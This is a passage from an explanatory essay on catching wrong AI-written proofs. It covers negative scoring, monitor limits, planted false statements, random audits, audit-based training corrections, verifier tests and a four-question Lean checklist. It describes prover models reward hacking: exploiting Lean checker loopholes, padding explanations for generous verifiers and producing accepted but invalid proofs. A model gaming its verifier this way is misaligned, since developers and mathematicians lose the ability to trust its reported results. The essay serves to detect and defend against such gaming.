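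Scoring in the third round, in October, also accounted for the time that wrong proofs waste. According to *From Solvers to Research*, an incorrect solution could receive a negative score, while a blank one received zero. If a correct proof earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, submitting a proof raises the expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be correct. One system, Siege, left five of the ten problems unanswered. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, had nine solutions rated correct, a rating that allows minor errors that are easy to fix. As the systems improve, referees will have fewer wrong proofs to find, but the remaining errors may be harder to see.

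### Understanding as a separate aim

In 1994 the mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians do more than produce theorems: "What we are producing is human understanding" (quoted in Collas 2026). Someone who understands a proof can explain why the theorem holds, see which assumptions matter and apply the method to other problems. A kernel's or referee's verdict that the proof is valid does not give a reader these abilities.

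Mathematicians could be confident that the Riemann hypothesis was true before anyone had written a complete explanation of the proof for human readers. Alpöge wrote in the note accompanying the proof that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument, so he released only the code. According to Fukui, a 265-page guide soon appeared, but it relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

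Turning a Lean proof into an explanation takes mathematical work. *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) presents a theorem that the system AxiomProver proved in Lean without human help. The Lean proof did not at first resemble the paper's argument. Writing the paper took much more than reformatting, because Lean code is written for a program that checks types.

Conventional papers can also leave readers with little understanding. Frieder, Bayer and colleagues, in *Data for Mathematical Copilots*, point out that the finished proofs in most AI training data omit failed attempts and the reasons for choosing each step. They recommend collecting "motivated proofs", George Pólya's 1949 term for proofs that explain how someone could have thought of the argument.

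If developers rewarded models for proofs that readers said they understood, they would be rewarding approval again, and people can feel they understand a wrong argument. It would be better to test whether readers can use the method to solve a new problem. Kempe's proof was invalid but would have passed this test, because Heawood used its colour swaps to prove that five colours are always enough. The swaps were still part of the method when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976.

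## Measuring and reducing the gap

When a developer trains a model on any of these verdicts, the reward usually rises. To find out how much of the rise comes from valid proofs and how much from accepted errors, the developer needs a separate source of information about correctness. Even a complete record of the training run's attempts, verdicts and changes to the model isn't enough.

### What the training record can't show

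Moya and colleagues prove limits on what a monitor can infer from the training record alone, even when the record contains everything the run produces, including the model's parameters and gradients. Proposition 4.1 shows that the monitor can't detect whether there are any accepted errors, because it raises the alarm equally often whether there are or not. Proposition 4.2 shows that it can't reliably identify the errors even given that some exist. For every accepted response, there is a case consistent with the record in which the monitor mislabels that response at least half the time. Proposition 4.3 shows that no adjustment to training based only on the record is guaranteed to make accepted errors less probable without also making correct responses less probable.

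To see why, suppose a verifier accepts four responses, A, B, C and D. In one possible world, only A and B are correct, and in another, only C and D are. If the same model is trained in both worlds with the same random numbers, its first response, the verifier's verdict and the training update are the same in both, so the next response is the same too. The two training records therefore stay identical however long training lasts. A monitor that reads them has to label A the same way in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. An adjustment that makes C and D rarer reduces errors in the first world but reduces correct responses in the second. The argument for Proposition 4.1 compares the first world with one in which all four responses are correct.

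This argument treats correctness as a set of arbitrary labels. But in mathematics, a proof's validity follows from its text and the axioms, so someone who reads the proof and knows the subject can rule out one of the worlds. The limits therefore apply to people who watch reward curves and acceptance rates without checking proofs. MiniMax's warning signs, such as the spread of proofs that open with "We are given", fall between watching those metrics and checking proofs. They help because the developers already have an idea of what bluffing looks like, and they can mislead if that idea is wrong.

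The limits also apply to a common safeguard, a penalty for moving far from the original model. If *K* is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from that model, the probability of an accepted error can differ from its original value by at most √(*K*/2). At *K* = 0.02 nats, that is 10 percentage points. At the 10 nats that OpenAI found typical for reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarizing text, the bound is above 1, so it places no limit on the change. The penalty also applies to good changes as much as bad ones, so if a model has moved from errors towards correct responses, the penalty pulls it back towards the errors.

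### Planted false statements

A developer can test a proof checker by including problems for which the right verdict is already known. Soon after Lean users exposed the DeepSeek bug, GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, proposed planting false statements among a prover's training problems. If the checker accepts a proof of one, it has a flaw. In a variant, the developer includes both a statement and its negation. If the axioms are consistent, a checker that accepts proofs of both is unsound. The developer doesn't need to know which of the two is true, so the variant also works on open problems.

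A few planted false statements can be enough to catch a model using a loophole. In each round of DeepSeek's training, the model made 32 attempts at each of 256 problems. If 8 of those problems were planted false statements and the model used a loophole in one attempt in 1,000, the chance of catching it would be about 23 per cent in one round and 92 per cent over ten.

These figures assume that the model uses the loophole as often on false statements as on true ones. Jason Rute replied that a language model may not try to prove something blatantly false. Statements that are almost true, such as Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero, should work better as tests.

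Developers also have to decide what to do when a planted statement passes. GasStationManager worried that discarding each model that gets caught and continuing with the others may select for models that avoid the traps. A model can only earn a reward on a false statement by using a loophole, so rewarding it would train it to use the loophole. Always giving zero on these statements could instead teach the model to recognize them. It seems safer to leave the planted statements out of the training updates. If one passes, the developers can stop the run, repair the checker and resume from a version of the model saved before it began using the loophole.

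Neither method can detect a true theorem that nobody intended, because the checker correctly accepts its proof and its negation has no proof. Trying to prove both "if *P* then *Q*" and "if *P* then not *Q*" catches one kind of misformalization, contradictory hypotheses like those in CombiBench. If nothing satisfies *P*, both statements are vacuously true, and a prover can prove both. Trying to prove the ordinary negation, "some case satisfies *P* but not *Q*", would not reveal the problem because that statement is false.

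GasStationManager also had two 2025 models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, read DeepSeek's faulty miniF2F proof without access to Lean. Both noticed that the `apply?` line did not prove its goal. But o3 also reported errors that did not exist, and both models rejected a different, valid DeepSeek proof because they could not follow its tactics. Newer models are probably better at this, but models that read proofs without Lean are most useful for choosing which proofs to check more carefully.

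### Random audits

In an audit, someone applies a more reliable and more costly check to a sample of accepted submissions. Unlike a planted statement, an audit can reveal any kind of error that the auditor is able to recognize, including a misstated theorem. If the error share is *e*, an audit of *n* randomly chosen submissions finds no errors with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the error share,

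*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. If 300 audits find no errors, the bound is about 1 per cent. The 17 accepted proofs in *QED* that experts confirmed give a bound of only 16 per cent, even if we treat them as a random sample.

The bound assumes that auditors catch every error in the sample. If they miss one error in five, finding none in 300 gives a bound of about 1.25 per cent. A larger problem is that auditors and the verifier may overlook the same errors, for example if both are language models from the same family. The bound then covers only the errors that the auditors can detect.

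The bound also stops being valid as the model changes, because every update alters which proofs the model writes. Even without training, it can stop being valid if the number of attempts per problem increases, since more attempts tend to raise the error share.

Developers therefore need to keep auditing, but small audits can catch a sudden, large rise in errors. If a loophole spreads until 30 per cent of accepted proofs should have been rejected, checking ten at random will find at least one of them with a probability of 97 per cent. If the share is only 1 per cent, a check of ten will miss them all about nine times out of ten.

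Purely random samples can also waste effort on easy problems. Suppose 10,000 accepted proofs include 100 on very hard problems, half of those 100 are wrong, and the other 9,900 are all valid. The overall error share is 0.5 per cent, and a random audit of 300 proofs has a 22 per cent chance of finding no errors. Auditing the 100 hard proofs would find all 50 errors. A developer can use a random sample to estimate the overall error share and a targeted one to find errors where they matter most.

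### Using audits to correct training

Audits can also change what a model learns. The simplest way is to estimate which change in the model's parameters would make the audited errors less probable, and add it to each training step. This can have side effects, because the same parameters determine how often the model writes correct responses. Moya and colleagues therefore use a method they call projection, which removes the part of the change that would alter the acceptance rate. If the correction lowers the probability of accepted errors without changing the acceptance rate, it must raise the probability of correct responses by the same amount.

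In the earlier example with three responses, let the probabilities be 0.1 for the correct response, 0.4 for the accepted error and 0.5 for the rejected response. Without projection, a correction of strength 1 lowers the probability of the accepted error at a rate of 0.099. Of this, 0.096 goes to the rejected response and only 0.003 to the correct one. With projection, the rate is only 0.011, but all of it goes to the correct response. The verifier's reward raises the probability of the accepted error at a rate of 0.096, so the projected correction has to be more than eight times as strong for the net effect to lower that probability.

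Theorem 5.1 gives a general guarantee. If the audits cover every accepted error the model produces, and the correction outweighs the push from the verifier's reward, accepted errors become less probable and correct responses more probable. The theorem also bounds the error share *q* at time *t*:

*q*(*t*) ≤ e^(−λκ*t*) *q*(0) + (*D*/4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκ*t*))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, λ is the strength of the correction, κ measures how effectively it can act on the errors, and *D* is an upper limit on the reward's push towards errors. The effect of the initial share fades over time, leaving at most *D*/(4λκ). Errors therefore aren't guaranteed to vanish while the reward keeps favouring them, but doubling λ halves this bound.

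In practice, developers can't audit every accepted response. If they audit each one with probability one quarter and count each error they find four times, their estimate of the number of errors will be right on average, though noisier than a full audit.

Moya and colleagues tested this on the small language model that replaced digits when its verifier checked only the last two. Each run had 20 rounds and 320 responses. The table gives averages over five runs.

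| Training | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verifier's reward only | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Correction without projection, all audited | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Correction without projection, a quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% |

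Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with about 293 for auditing all of them. Projection did not improve the final results, but it sped up learning. On a separate set of problems, correctness after five rounds with full auditing was 85.0 per cent with projection and 65.6 per cent without it.

The results are impressive, but the task was unusually favourable. The main error, copying a wrong hint, varied little from case to case, so auditing a few cases helped the model avoid it in the others. Invalid proofs vary far more. In another of their experiments, which used a small neural network and a fixed set of audited responses, accepted errors remained common when the audited set included only a small fraction of them.

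The audits also made no errors and took no human work, because a program had the right answers. If checking a research proof takes 20 hours, 72 audits take 1,440 hours. If the auditors all miss the same kind of error, the correction can't steer the model away from it.

### Testing a verifier before training

Some weaknesses show up before any training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) uses a test case outside mathematics where the true reward can be calculated exactly. A set of access rules allowed or blocked an action based on ten features, such as the user's role, and a model had to explain why. A program could work out the real reasons in all 124,416 possible situations.

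The researchers wrote explanations of known quality and had seven kinds of flawed verifier score them. They measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. They also recorded whether each verifier scored explanations too high or too low on average. They then used these verifiers to train a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps.

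A verifier that checked only the decision, much as answer matching checks only the answer, had a selection error of 0.504, so it was no better than chance at recognizing good reasons. In training, its reward quickly reached the maximum, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

Another verifier checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing extra features never lowers this verifier's score, so its scores were too high. Its selection error was 0.208. During training, the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three mattered. By the end, the verifier's score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to an average of 0.871.

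The selection error alone does not predict such failures. Random noise could produce an even larger selection error in the audit, but in training it only weakened what the model learned. An overly generous verifier was more harmful when the model could easily exploit it. Arunkumar and colleagues found that the generous verifier caused harm in all ten replication runs, but the amount of harm varied in ways they could not explain.

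They also found a language-model judge harmless, but this is weak evidence that it would stay harmless in longer runs. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier also looked sound on ordinary test answers and early in training. Deliberate attacks would have exposed its flaws sooner. A useful test set therefore has to include answers no honest solver would write, but it still covers only the tricks the testers thought of. A short, heavily audited trial run can uncover others.

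### Four questions for a Lean proof

People who merely want to use a published theorem can't change how anyone trained the model. For AI-generated Lean code, Buzzard's Xena post gives four questions to ask before believing the result. As a procedure, they come to this:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one? Find the main theorem in the code, read it together with the definitions it uses, and compare it with the paper.
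2. Does the code compile? Run it in a sandbox, since AI-generated code could in theory delete your files. The Lean community guidelines add that the build has to include the file with the main theorem, because otherwise it can succeed without checking the proof.
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated? Use an axiom report and comparator, which rule out unfinished proofs, added assumptions and altered statements.
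4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? Recheck it with independent kernels, for example with the command `lake check --paranoid`, which de Moura describes. Use up-to-date versions, since the Collatz "disproof" got past an old version of nanoda.

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a good example because it has a short statement and an enormous proof. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) prints the final theorem, which requires *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than 0 and *n* to be at least 3. These conditions avoid the mistake in Buzzard's two-line version. The theorem mentions only natural numbers, powers and the order relation, so a reader can check its statement without studying the new definitions in the code. The statement also matches the one in mathlib, which mathlib's maintainers had checked.

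The second question was harder to answer because Buzzard could compile the code only on a borrowed machine. The Next Web reports that compiling it takes nearly twenty times as long as compiling mathlib.

For the third, the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and comparator confirmed that it proves mathlib's statement. For the fourth, Anthropic lists nanoda as a further checker. Buzzard also looked for cheating by having an AI agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. It flagged about 100 of the 13.4 million lines, few enough for a person to read. Such lines are a sensible place to look because the kernel exploits in de Moura's August postmortem relied on metaprogramming.

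These answers strongly support the theorem but give much less support to any written proof of it. The code follows a 1995 exposition of Andrew Wiles's argument, according to Xena Project's *FLT* (2026). When Asher had AI agents compare selected intermediate results with the papers, some were narrower or used different definitions. None of the differences revealed an error in the papers or the code.

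For less famous results, the first question may well cause the most trouble. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies all four questions to 26 Lean files behind an AI-written website. Every kernel accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, but the fixes changed no statements. However, 13 sentences on the site claimed more than the files proved, and the review listed 20 further discrepancies to look at later.

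The site also had a problem with the third question. The command `lake check` lists the axioms behind everything it exports, including Lean's own basic library, so it can list an axiom that the theorem being checked does not use. Only `#print axioms`, run on that theorem, gives the right list.

### What each method costs

The methods cover different errors, so a good result from one doesn't make the others unnecessary.

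| Method | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted false statements | Loopholes the model also uses on those statements | Unintended theorems, and loopholes it uses selectively | A small share of training attempts |
| Statement and negation pairs | Unsound checking, even on open problems | Unintended theorems, and flaws that help only one side | Attempts at both statements |
| Random audits | Any error the auditor recognizes | Rare errors, and changes since the audit | About 300 clean checks for a 1% bound |
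| Audit correction | Errors similar to the audited ones | Errors the auditors miss or rarely see | Reliable labels throughout training |
| Tests before training | Weaknesses the testers think of | Tricks that only a search finds | Examples of known quality, including attacks |
| Buzzard's four questions | Wrong statements, incomplete proofs, known kernel bugs | Errors in the written argument, and flaws all kernels share | Expert reading, sometimes a very large machine |

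Expert time is usually the scarcest of these resources, so it makes sense to spend it where programs can't help. For a Lean prover, that means reading statements and definitions, since programs can do most of the proof checking. For a model that writes proofs in prose, experts have to read the arguments, and they should start with hard problems on which the verifier accepted only a few of many attempts.
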